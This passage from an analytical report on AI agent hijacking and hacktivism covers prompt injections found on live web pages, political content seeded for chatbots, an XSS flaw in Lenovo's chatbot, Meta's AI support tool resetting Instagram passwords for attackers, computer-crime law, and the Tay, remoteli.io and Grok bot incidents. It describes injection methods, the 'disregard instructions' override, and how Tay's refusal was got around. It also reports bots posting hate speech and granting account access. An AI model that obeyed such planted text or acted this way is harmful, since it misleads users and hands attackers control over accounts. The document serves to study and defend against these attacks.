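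WhatsApp wrote the instructions itself, so this was not a hijack, and Redact did not test whether the chatbot obeyed them. But an operator that wants its agent to follow instructions in help pages can't also protect it by having it ignore every instruction it finds there. An intruder or a disgruntled employee who could edit the pages might therefore be able to steer the agent. Redact also got an embarrassing story about WhatsApp's chatbot just by reading the pages' code, which any activist could have done.

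### Injections on live web pages

People have planted many instructions for AI systems on the web, but few resemble political attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove pages that only discussed the subject.

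This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, raised the total to 15,387. The researchers used these engines only to find more examples, so the Common Crawl figures are the better measure of how common injections are.

The researchers sorted the injections by objective, sometimes assigning more than one. More than half (8,894) were meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce nonsense such as random numbers. Another goal, found in 4,093 injections, was to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, while 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. A further objective was to influence reputation (1,521), and many of these injections promoted a product or called for a good review. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and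 2,632 had no clear purpose beyond overriding the model's instructions.

Those 13 injections, and another 157 intended to make a system run harmful commands such as deleting a database, mainly targeted customer support agents. Together they make up about 1% of the total. Khodayari and colleagues also list support agents among the targets of some other injections, such as those demanding good reviews, but do not count them separately.

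None of these objectives is political in the usual sense. The closest is website owners' protest against AI companies that copy their work. One owner told any AI system reading the page to delete itself. But these owners write on their own pages and mainly address crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. To redirect the railway's agent this way, a hacktivist would have to post on the railway's website. Posts by users accounted for only 220 of the Common Crawl injections (1.8%).

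The search could have missed political cases. It relied on known phrases and may have missed injections in other languages. Common Crawl also contains little material from behind logins, including social media feeds, where a political attacker might prefer to work.

Most of the injections were weak. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of them. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials, and the smallest models did so in 8%. The rates were only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input kept more of the page's structure, partly because some models could not handle the longer input. The plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied mostly gave their chatbots plain text, the riskier format. Their planted comment also worked better than most of these injections, probably because they wrote it for a particular chatbot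 and tool, whereas most live injections address any AI system that reads the page.

Even a weak injection has many chances to work if it stays in place. The researchers found year-old copies of some of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. But most of those pages belonged to the people who had planted the text, and a hostile comment on the railway's site would probably disappear sooner.

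### Political content written for chatbots

Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a political message can also publish it where the chatbots will find it, without giving them any instructions. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites discovered by VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm. The sites have names such as "Peach State Bulletin" and cover races in at least 14 US states in about 460 pages. They state hundreds of times, in slightly different words, that a certain candidate is the stronger choice on housing, taxes or another issue. They also cite one another and explicitly allow the crawlers of the major US AI companies.

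VisionHeight confirmed that the AI search service Perplexity had cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer. The firm has not attributed the network to anyone, and a single confirmed citation provides little evidence about the network's effect on voters.

This is seeding, which differs from hijacking because the chatbot does what its operator authorised. Perplexity's service is meant to answer questions using web sources, and here it relied on a bad one. A filter for planted commands would find none on these pages, because they contain only claims. The remedy is to choose sources more carefully.

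The same kind of text can hijack an agent with a narrower job. An activist might post a comment on the railway's website claiming that Saturday's trains are running, and the support agent might repeat it as fact. The comment contains no instruction, but the railway never authorised its agent to use passengers' comments as a timetable, so the agent has still misled passengers for the activist's ends. Keeping such comments away from the agent prevents both this and prompt injection.

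### The web page or account behind the agent

An agent's reply usually appears on a web page, and a badly built page may run part of the reply as code. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the outlet's researchers got Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot, to include code in an answer. The customer's browser ran the code instead of displaying it as text. This is a form of cross-site scripting (XSS), an old flaw in which a website runs code that an outsider supplied.

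Lenovo's server also stored the conversation. If the attacker asked to speak to a human, the code would run again in the browser of the employee who opened the chat. It would send the attacker that employee's session cookie, the token that keeps someone logged in. The attacker might then be able to enter Lenovo's support system as that employee without a password. Cybernews suggests that an attacker might also have been able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but its researchers did not try this.

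Like the Eurostar case, this was a research finding, not an attack. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers found and reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, and Lenovo had mitigated it by 18 August. Eurostar's page also ran code from its chatbot's replies, but Donald demonstrated this only in his own browser. Mldangelo accepts that this was a real bug, but of low severity.

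An employee's session could be more useful to a hacktivist than the chatbot, because he could use it to read and publish customers' conversations or write to customers as a member of staff. The operator can prevent this without relying on the model to resist manipulation, by removing code from the agent's replies before they reach a browser and by restricting what the page is allowed to load and run.

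An attacker who has the operator's login doesn't need to trick the model. If he steals the password to the dashboard where the railway configures its agent, he can rewrite the system prompt. The agent will then give every passenger the strikers' message while correctly following its instructions. Multi-factor authentication helps prevent this, as it does for a social media account.

Software keys need separate protection because they usually work without a second check. Kaya and colleagues found that one plugin, used on more than 130 websites, sent the site owner's OpenAI key to every visitor's browser. Anyone who copied the key could use up the owner's credit. The researchers also checked 200 websites and found 13 chatbots that had stopped answering because they had exceeded their OpenAI quota, though there is no evidence that an attacker was responsible. Operators can prevent this exposure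 by keeping the key on the server, and they should replace any key that has leaked.

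## Misusing a support agent's powers: the Instagram takeovers of 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts. They did not need to steal the passwords because an AI support tool run by Meta, Instagram's owner, sent password resets to email addresses that they supplied. On 31 May, pro-Iranian messages appeared on two of those accounts, one belonging to a senior member of the US Space Force and the other an archive of Barack Obama's White House.

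The agent did not write those messages. It let the attackers into the accounts, and they did the posting themselves.

### From launch to discovery

Meta introduced its AI support assistant because people who lost access to an account had little hope of reaching a human. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the security reporter Brian Krebs, quotes a description of recoveries that took weeks. In its launch announcement in March, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically responding in under five seconds. It could take actions such as resetting passwords on Facebook, and would later be able to do so on Instagram. Meta had also begun to offer it to people locked out of Facebook or Instagram, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

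The same announcement described other AI systems that could recognise an account takeover from a combination of signs, such as a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, but those systems did not prevent the 2026 takeovers.

Hackers seem to have found the weakness almost at once. *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (Koebler, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, reported that a Telegram channel had posted about it at the end of March. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give a later date for the breach, 17 April. Both dates could be right if the first hackers kept the method to themselves for a while, or if Meta could not trace the earliest cases.

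In the last days of May, the method spread widely. Telegram users shared instructions and lists of desirable usernames, and pro-Iranian hackers released what they said was a video of a takeover. *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that TechCrunch had checked the mailbox visible in one such recording and confirmed that the verification code arrived there.

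By then the US had been at war with Iran for three months, and the Space Force had helped hamper Iran's defences, according to CP24's *Hackers breach senior U.S. Space Force official's Instagram account* (2026). On the evening of Sunday 31 May, the attackers posted on the account of Chief Master Sergeant John Bentivegna, the force's most senior enlisted member. C4ISRNET (2026), a defence news site, reports that one post showed Imam Ali, a revered figure in Shia Islam, holding his sword. Another used recordings of "Hanoi Hannah", who broadcast propaganda to American troops during the Vietnam War, with a caption warning that "this is your fate if you get close to the Middle East". The attackers also posted a video of Ali Larijani, an Iranian security official who had died in an Israeli airstrike in March, and a picture of Jon Snow from *Game of Thrones* with the words "Abu Al-Ahmar Army" and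 a call to ban "the accounts of the haters".

The Obama White House account, inactive since 2017, showed the same image of Ali. It also showed a photograph of Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian officer killed by a US drone strike in 2020, and the line "The White House is under Shiites' control".

Neither set of posts stayed up long, though nobody has published exact times. Task & Purpose, the military news site that broke the Space Force story, says that the attackers held Bentivegna's account for several hours and that their posts were gone by 1 a.m. Eastern time on Monday. Bentivegna had warned people about them on Facebook at around 8.30 p.m. For the Obama account, Newsweek's *Instagram Hack Includes Obama White House Account* (2026) says only that the posts were up briefly. Probably few people saw the Space Force posts on the account itself, which had just over 1,000 followers according to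 the Washington Examiner's *Space Force Instagram account hijacked with Iranian propaganda* (2026), but screenshots then spread through unofficial military pages on Reddit and Facebook.

Meta discovered the flaw that same Sunday. It disabled the tool that day and cancelled every outstanding reset link issued through the faulty route, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. Meta then required the holders of all potentially affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again.

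Meta's filing in Maine lists a total of 20,225 people, which is an upper limit. According to the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users whose password the tool had reset, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably logged in to. Some of those logins may have been by the real owners, who had used the tool as Meta intended.

The Maine listing does not specify whether the total is worldwide. Meta counted 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 3.4 million inhabitants. The same rate across the whole US would give about 6,700 people, so the total probably includes many in other countries, though two small states are weak evidence for a national estimate.

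### The confused deputy

Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) calls the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own powers. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a company's compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can execute. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one of them chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

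That user didn't have permission to alter the billing records, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, but nothing checked whether the user who had requested it was allowed to make the change.

Instagram's recovery system failed in a similar way. A password reset has to verify someone's identity without the password, usually by sending a link or code to the email address already on the account. Anyone who can open that mailbox is presumably the owner. But if the person requesting the reset can supply the address, access to the mailbox no longer shows that they own the account. Instagram's system could reset passwords for other people's accounts, and it did so for strangers because nothing checked whether the address they gave matched the one on file.

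Always using the address on file would not help people who have lost their old mailbox as well as their password, and they are among those who most need help. They have to give a new address and prove who they are in some other way, and a plausible chat message is not sufficient proof.

### A missing check or a persuaded chatbot

In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to verify that the address supplied matched the one on the account. According to Meta, the system sent a reset link when it should have rejected the request.

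Other accounts focus on the chatbot. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that attackers persuaded the chatbot to give them access, and cites experts who call this prompt injection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, says in *Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (2026) that attackers asked repeatedly until the chatbot complied.

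The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Missing check | Persuaded chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Ordinary code behind the chatbot | The chatbot's judgement |
| What attackers would find | A plain request works whenever the account lacks other protection | Success depends on wording or persistence |
| Remedy | Verify the address in code, then bring the tool back | Make the chatbot harder to persuade, send suspicious cases to a human, or take the power away |
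| Risk after the remedy | Other missing checks | New wording that works |

Most of the public evidence fits the explanation that a check was missing. The request in the videos was short and polite, with no attempt to override the chatbot's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison thought the case hardly qualified as a prompt injection, and he blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed a complete takeover in one go (Willison, 2026). The scale of the attacks also supports this explanation, since a method that needed patient persuasion would be harder to repeat on thousands of accounts. FDD mentions repeated requests but gives no source. Koebler saw a message warning that the method worked on only some of the usernames in a list, but the other accounts may have had MFA.

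Meta has an interest in blaming a bug, because fixing one is easier than defending the decision to give a chatbot these powers. It has not published the conversations or the tool's design, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had instructions to check identity and ignored them. The letter also does not account for everything in the reports. Malwarebytes says attackers apparently used deepfake videos of account owners to get past extra security checks, which would be a different failure from the one Meta describes. Malwarebytes also repeats a claim by the blog TheCyberSecGuru that someone was circulating a second method, which used hidden characters to manipulate the AI. That would be prompt injection in the full sense, but nobody has confirmed the claim.

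Even if attackers persuaded the chatbot in some cases, a working check on the address would have stopped the reset that Meta describes. Making the chatbot harder to persuade would be less reliable, because a good liar might still deceive it. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls", which fits both explanations.

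It also makes the phrase "functioned as intended" look too generous. A support tool includes the code that carries out its requests, and the harm to a customer who loses an account is the same whichever part contained the bug.

FDD recommends human review of unusual requests and checks on the user's device and past behaviour. It also wants to bar AI systems from changing sensitive account data unless the user is already logged in. That rule would have prevented the takeovers, but it would also have ended account recovery by chatbot, since people who need recovery can't log in. Meta plans to repair the faulty check before it relaunches the tool and is reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. If Meta's explanation is right, the repair should work however attackers word their requests.

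### Whether MFA and the fix held

According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said their method failed against every account with MFA. They had no obvious reason to play down their success. Meta likewise wrote in its letter that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

Some reports seem to contradict this. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* says hackers could request resets even for accounts with two-factor authentication. But a reset only changes the password, and the second proof of identity comes at login, so both statements can be true. Newsweek quotes a stronger claim from Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, that the attackers had "fully bypassed" two-factor authentication. Meta's total cannot settle this because, by definition,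 it leaves out accounts with that protection. The better evidence indicates that two-factor authentication worked, which would mean that neither of the two defaced accounts had it switched on.

Reports that the takeovers continued after Meta's fix are also unconfirmed. Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, and hackers were saying on their Telegram channels that the method no longer worked. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says that attacks reportedly continued after the announcement, and FDD says that users continued to report hacking attempts.

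At least some of these reports have a more innocent explanation. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), Instagram alerted affected people that week by sending them password reset notifications. Such a message would look much like another attack to a worried user. Other people may have discovered only then that they had lost an account days earlier. Attackers may also have found a second route, but no published evidence shows a takeover through the disabled tool after 31 May.

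### Political posts among thousands of thefts

The takeovers appear in the record of hacktivism because of two accounts out of as many as 20,225. The other known victims had no particular political importance. They included the beauty retailer Sephora, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong and, as MacRumors (2026) reported, the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned the username @albert.

His username suggests why, since short names and common words are rare on Instagram and collectors pay for them. Some attackers stole accounts for profit. Koebler found a Telegram user inviting others to submit one-letter to four-letter names with a price, and MacRumors quotes a researcher who said that black-market channels had made a lot of money from Meta's AI.

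The same people may have defaced accounts and stolen valuable usernames. According to Krebs on Security, whoever ran the Telegram account that published the pro-Iranian video also linked to screenshots of the defacements and boasted of seizing short usernames together worth more than half a million dollars. If that is accurate, the group had a political message and a profitable business, and either could have been its main motive.

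Taken by themselves, the two defacements look political. A thief who planned to sell the Obama White House's account is unlikely to have filled it with Iranian propaganda. The posts about Hanoi Hannah and Larijani addressed American troops during a war, and a Space Force account suited that message. The Jon Snow picture suggests that the attackers were also showing off, but they could still have had a political motive. It is reasonable to call these two takeovers hacktivism if the attackers acted by choice.

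That condition remains unproven. The Washington Examiner refers to "regime-aligned hackers" but offers no evidence that Tehran directed them, and the Space Force would not say who was responsible. Iranian hackers had leaked emails and photos from the FBI director's personal account in March, so a state operation is plausible. But the posts were crude and varied, and could also have come from a few sympathisers who had found instructions on Telegram.

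The hacktivists wanted an audience, which conflicted with the thieves' need to keep a profitable flaw hidden from Meta. The thieves had been exploiting it quietly for at least six weeks. The political posts put it in the news, and Meta shut down the tool the day they appeared. Something else may have alerted the company, since the instructions were also spreading rapidly that day.

The messages were aimed at the US government, so Meta, which ran the agent, was not the political target either. The attackers used its agent only to get into the accounts. The episode still hurt Meta, whose shares fell by more than 5%, according to Reuters. An organisation can therefore be harmed by an agent it does not run. The railway from the earlier examples might keep AI away from its own accounts and still lose its Instagram page during the strike through the platform's support tool. It could not fix Meta's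 code, but it could switch on MFA as a precaution.

### Whether asking for access is a break-in

No one is publicly known to have been arrested for the takeovers, and Reuters could not identify the hackers. If prosecutors find them, they will have to apply laws written for computer break-ins to a conversation with a chatbot.

In the US the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeding authorised access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. His job entitled him to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken this law, because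 it covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts one is allowed to enter. The Court described the test as whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether a contract or policy can close the gate, or only a technical barrier.

Under this test, opening a support chat with Meta was probably lawful, since Meta invited users to do it. Logging in to someone else's account was probably unlawful, because the password is there to keep other people out and resetting it gave the attackers no right to the account.

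A court would probably not accept a defendant's argument that Meta's own system gave him the means to enter. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program had entered computers through flaws in their email and user-lookup software. The court reasoned that he had not used that software for anything related to its intended function. The legal scholar Orin Kerr similarly argues in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that access is unauthorised when someone gets around a requirement to prove identity. Meta's statement that the tool "functioned as intended" could help a defendant slightly, but Meta also wrote in the same letter that the system sent the reset links incorrectly.

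The law is much less clear when an attacker only makes a chatbot say something. A strike supporter who gets the railway's agent to praise the drivers has used a chat open to everyone and received text. After *Van Buren*, his political purpose should not make this unauthorised access. If he extracts the system prompt, the railway could argue that he obtained off-limits information, because the prompt included an instruction to keep it secret. The prompt is written in ordinary sentences, like a policy, but it also operates inside the computer and sometimes blocks attempts to extract it. A court could treat it as either a technical barrier or a written rule that does not close off access.

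Another provision of the Act may matter more for agents with tools. It punishes anyone who knowingly sends information or a command to a computer and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data. Someone who got the railway's agent to cancel strangers' bookings might fall under this provision even though he was allowed to use the chat.

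Scholars were considering such questions before the term "prompt injection" existed. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Kumar, Penney and colleagues examined several attacks on machine-learning systems, including reprogramming one to do a task its owner never intended. They concluded that the same attack might be illegal in one part of the US and legal in another, because courts disagreed about the Act. They also correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren*. That ruling ended part of the disagreement, but many prompt injection cases would depend on the question the Court left open about policies and technical barriers.

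Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 can apply at an earlier stage. A person commits the basic offence if he causes a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, and knows that this access is unauthorised. He does not have to defeat a security measure or actually gain access. An attacker in Britain could therefore have committed the offence by sending the request to Meta's chatbot, before any reset arrived. Access is unauthorised when he lacks consent from a person entitled to control it, and it is hard to see how a faulty program's compliance could amount to Meta's consent.

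British courts have also recognised that an invitation to use a system has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The trial judge found no case to answer because the server existed to receive email, but the High Court held that the owner's implied consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a railway with a public chatbot consents to questions from strangers, but perhaps not to attempts to use the chatbot against the railway. However, *Lennon* concerned mass emailing under a different section of the Act, and a court might hesitate to apply the same reasoning to a single request that the chatbot say something kind about the drivers.

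Motive can matter under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, which expressly covers false statements made to machines. The offender must intend to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it. A thief who claims to own an account so he can sell its username may well meet that condition, while a hacktivist who tells the same lie to post propaganda may not.

US prosecutors have treated account hijacking as an ordinary computer crime even when the motive was political. The Department of Justice charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army with a conspiracy that included the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House. They allegedly stole usernames and passwords through deceptive emails, so the charges did not test how the law applies when a company's own system gives an attacker access.

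Victims may struggle to recover anything from Meta. In January 2026, before the takeovers, a federal judge dismissed claims by Facebook users that the company had failed to protect their hacked accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the users had not identified any promise in the terms of service that Meta had broken, though the judge allowed them to try again. Class Action U, a claims site, has since advertised the Instagram case to potential clients in *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* (2026), but this does not show that anyone has sued. Instagram users who sued could quote Meta's admission that its system failed to verify the email address, but they would still have to show that Meta had a duty to them to verify it.

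## Making social media bots post an attacker's message

Making a social media bot post an attacker's message is the form of agent hijacking closest to defacement. The people who defaced two Instagram accounts in 2026 had to get into each account before they could post. An attacker can make a bot that replies in public post a message without getting into its account, and the reply can spread before any employee has read it.

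Unlike a defaced homepage, a hijacked reply usually appears in a thread, below the message that provoked it. Outsiders can therefore often see what the user asked for and check an operator's claim that users manipulated its bot, at least until someone deletes the posts.

| Bot | Who caused the output | Route | Likely motive | How long it lasted | What the operator changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
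| Tay, March 2016 | Twitter users, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan | A built-in repeat function | Trolling | Less than 16 hours | Took Tay offline and later released a bot that avoided politics |
| remoteli.io, September 2022 | Hundreds of Twitter users | Direct prompt injection | Amusement | About a day | Shut the bot down |
| Grok, May 2025 | Probably an employee | An unauthorised change to the system prompt | Unknown | Hours | Published the prompts, tightened review and set up constant monitoring |
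| Grok, July 2025 | The operator, with users' posts as triggers | Instructions to be provocative and match the tone of a thread | Livelier replies for the operator, provocation for some users | 16 hours, by the operator's account | Removed the instructions and added a filter for hate speech |

### Tay's repeat function

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It imitated the slang of a teenage girl, and its developers designed it to pick up new language from the people it talked to. Tay predated the large language models behind the later bots, and people could misuse it without prompt injection.

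Tay produced harmless banter for the first few hours. At about 16:50, a user found an undocumented function that made Tay repeat whatever he typed, according to a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

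Tay had some protection, but users could get around it with the repeat function. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduces one exchange in which a user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark and Tay declined to comment. The user then got the remark by using the repeat function. Other users found that Tay would circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and they gave it a picture of Hitler.

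Tay tweeted more than 95,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account. It posted about 100 tweets a minute, too many for employees to read each one before it went out.

Observers disagree about how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it had just repeated. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the worst posts were echoes, and quotes The Verge, which searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest had copied users. But when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, though a single odd answer could also have come from the public data on which Microsoft first trained it. Echoing probably accounts for most of the abuse. Learning would be the more serious weakness, because Tay would then use an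 attacker's words in replies to people who had asked innocent questions.

Much of the text was neo-Nazi propaganda, so some participants may have had a political aim. But the reports mostly describe trolls who wanted to see how extreme the bot's posts would get, which fits mischief better than hacktivism.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but also took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Microsoft had stress-tested Tay and had a similar bot in China with some 40 million users, but this experience evidently did little to prepare it for Twitter. Its next English-language bot, Zo, broke off conversations about politics and religion.

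### A job-listing bot and plain English

Six years later, users made another bot post their messages without needing a special function. The Twitter bot of Remoteli.io, a website that listed remote jobs, answered tweets about remote work with cheerful remarks. It ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. On 15 September 2022, users discovered that they could make the bot post something else by telling it to disregard its instructions.

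This happened days after researchers drew attention to the weakness and Willison (2022) named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He adds that the company released the bot the same day.

Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot* reported that users got the bot to claim responsibility for the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle and its crew in 1986. Asked for a threat against the president, the bot replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". Another user extracted its system prompt, which required it to use "we" and to have a positive attitude towards remote work. The use of "we" explains why the threat read like a company statement. Few readers can have taken the threat seriously, because the required attitude led the bot to bring remote work into it, which made it absurd.

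Hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). They were plainly doing it for fun, but a hacktivist could have used the same method. Willison pointed out that it didn't require programming skills. Developers have since trained their models to give more weight to the operator's instructions, so this crude approach should fail more often today.

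### An insider's change to Grok

The people who misused Tay and the remoteli.io bot were outsiders. In May 2025 the source of the trouble was inside the company.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that users ask Grok questions by tagging its account, and it often answers in a public post. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. A South African court had called the idea that white people there face genocide "imagined". One user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay got a reply about farm murders that didn't mention baseball.

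The users who received these answers had not raised the subject, so they can't have manipulated the bot into discussing it. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" made to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process.

If that is accurate, an insider hijacked the agent, and did so far more effectively than an outsider normally could. A user who tricks a bot gets one reply or a thread of replies, while this single edit put the message into conversations all over the platform. The model was following its system prompt, so the insider didn't have to deceive it.

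Whether the incident was hacktivism depends on the employee's motive, which xAI has not disclosed. The topic was political. Days earlier, the Trump administration had resettled a group of white South Africans as refugees. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", as SpaceDaily notes. The employee might have been promoting a cause, trying to discredit the company, or trying to please its owner.

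Something close to the last of these has already happened. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "because they thought it would help", and that Musk was not involved. A change made for that reason would not count as hacktivism, but it would produce the same sort of post as a hacktivist's change.

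Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, and another that "some rogue employee" was to blame. These replies are weak evidence of the cause. A model may be able to report what its system prompt contains, but it has no way to determine who edited the prompt or why, and it may be repeating what people on X are saying.

The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published its statement. It then promised to post Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock. These were sensible remedies for an insider's change, but they offered much less protection against a bad instruction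 that the company had approved.

### The operator's own instructions

In June 2025, Musk announced a rewrite of Grok and asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. Many of the suggestions were false, and some denied the Holocaust. It isn't known whether xAI trained on any of them, but anyone with a cause can respond to a public request for training material.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling the bot to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism.

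xAI apologised on the night of 11 July, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. It traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had unexpectedly brought back some old instructions. Three of them did the damage. Grok was to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging answer and to reinforce hate speech that was already in the thread.

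This explains a good deal, particularly why Grok took on the tone of the people around it, but other evidence suggests that the accidental update was not the whole cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a reply of 5 July, two days before the update, in which Grok repeated the antisemitic trope that Jewish people dominate Hollywood's leadership. By then, xAI had also deliberately added the instruction about politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the company removed that instruction on 8 July, which suggests xAI thought it might be harmful.

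The New York Times tested how far xAI's prompt changes moved Grok's political answers, with no hostile user involved. According to the technology site The Decoder, the changes had pushed Grok to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the system prompt strongly influenced its answers but did not fully control them.

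Publishing the prompts, one of the remedies from May, did not help here. Willison looked through the prompts xAI had published and did not find the line about offending the politically correct, so an outsider relying on them in July would not have known it existed.

Grok's instructions caused both the May and July incidents. xAI disowned the May change, saying that someone had evaded review to make it, but it had written the July instructions itself, though it restored some of them by mistake. Only the May incident fits the definition of a hijack. xAI hadn't authorised Grok's praise for Hitler in July, but an attacker isn't needed to explain why Grok was so easily led.

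### When users are to blame

On 9 July, before xAI published its findings, Musk gave a different explanation. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok’s Hate Speech Came From It Being ‘Too Eager’* reports that he replied "Exactly" to an X user who claimed that people had prompted the hate speech. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. On 12 July, after xAI had blamed its own instructions, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the underlying model, before xAI adds any instructions.

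All three explanations could be partly true. A model trained on a lot of hateful text can produce more of it, a careless system prompt makes that more likely, and a user's question triggers it. But people outside xAI would bear much of the responsibility only under the first explanation.

The public record offers some ways to test a claim of manipulation:

- If users supplied the offending words, or told the bot to write them, manipulation is a good explanation. It is a poor one if the bot came up with them in answer to an ordinary question.
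- If people who took no part in the attack received the same kind of output, something behind the bot had probably changed.
- If the output starts and stops with the operator's own updates while users behave much as before, the updates are the likelier cause.

The claim is most accurate for remoteli.io, whose bot wrote what users told it to write. It is also accurate for most of Tay's abusive posts, because the repeat function let users dictate the text, but not for the answer about Gervais. It is not at all accurate for the "white genocide" replies, and xAI did not make the claim about them.

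Some users were clearly baiting Grok in July 2025. Several of its worst replies followed posts by a troll account that had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". One user then asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem". Grok named Hitler in reply to this leading question, which hadn't mentioned him. Engadget reports that some of the other Nazi references came without any prompting. After xAI's fix, trolls still called for the return of "MechaHitler", but Grok answered that this had been a bug. The users' behaviour alone therefore can't explain Grok's posts from a few days earlier.

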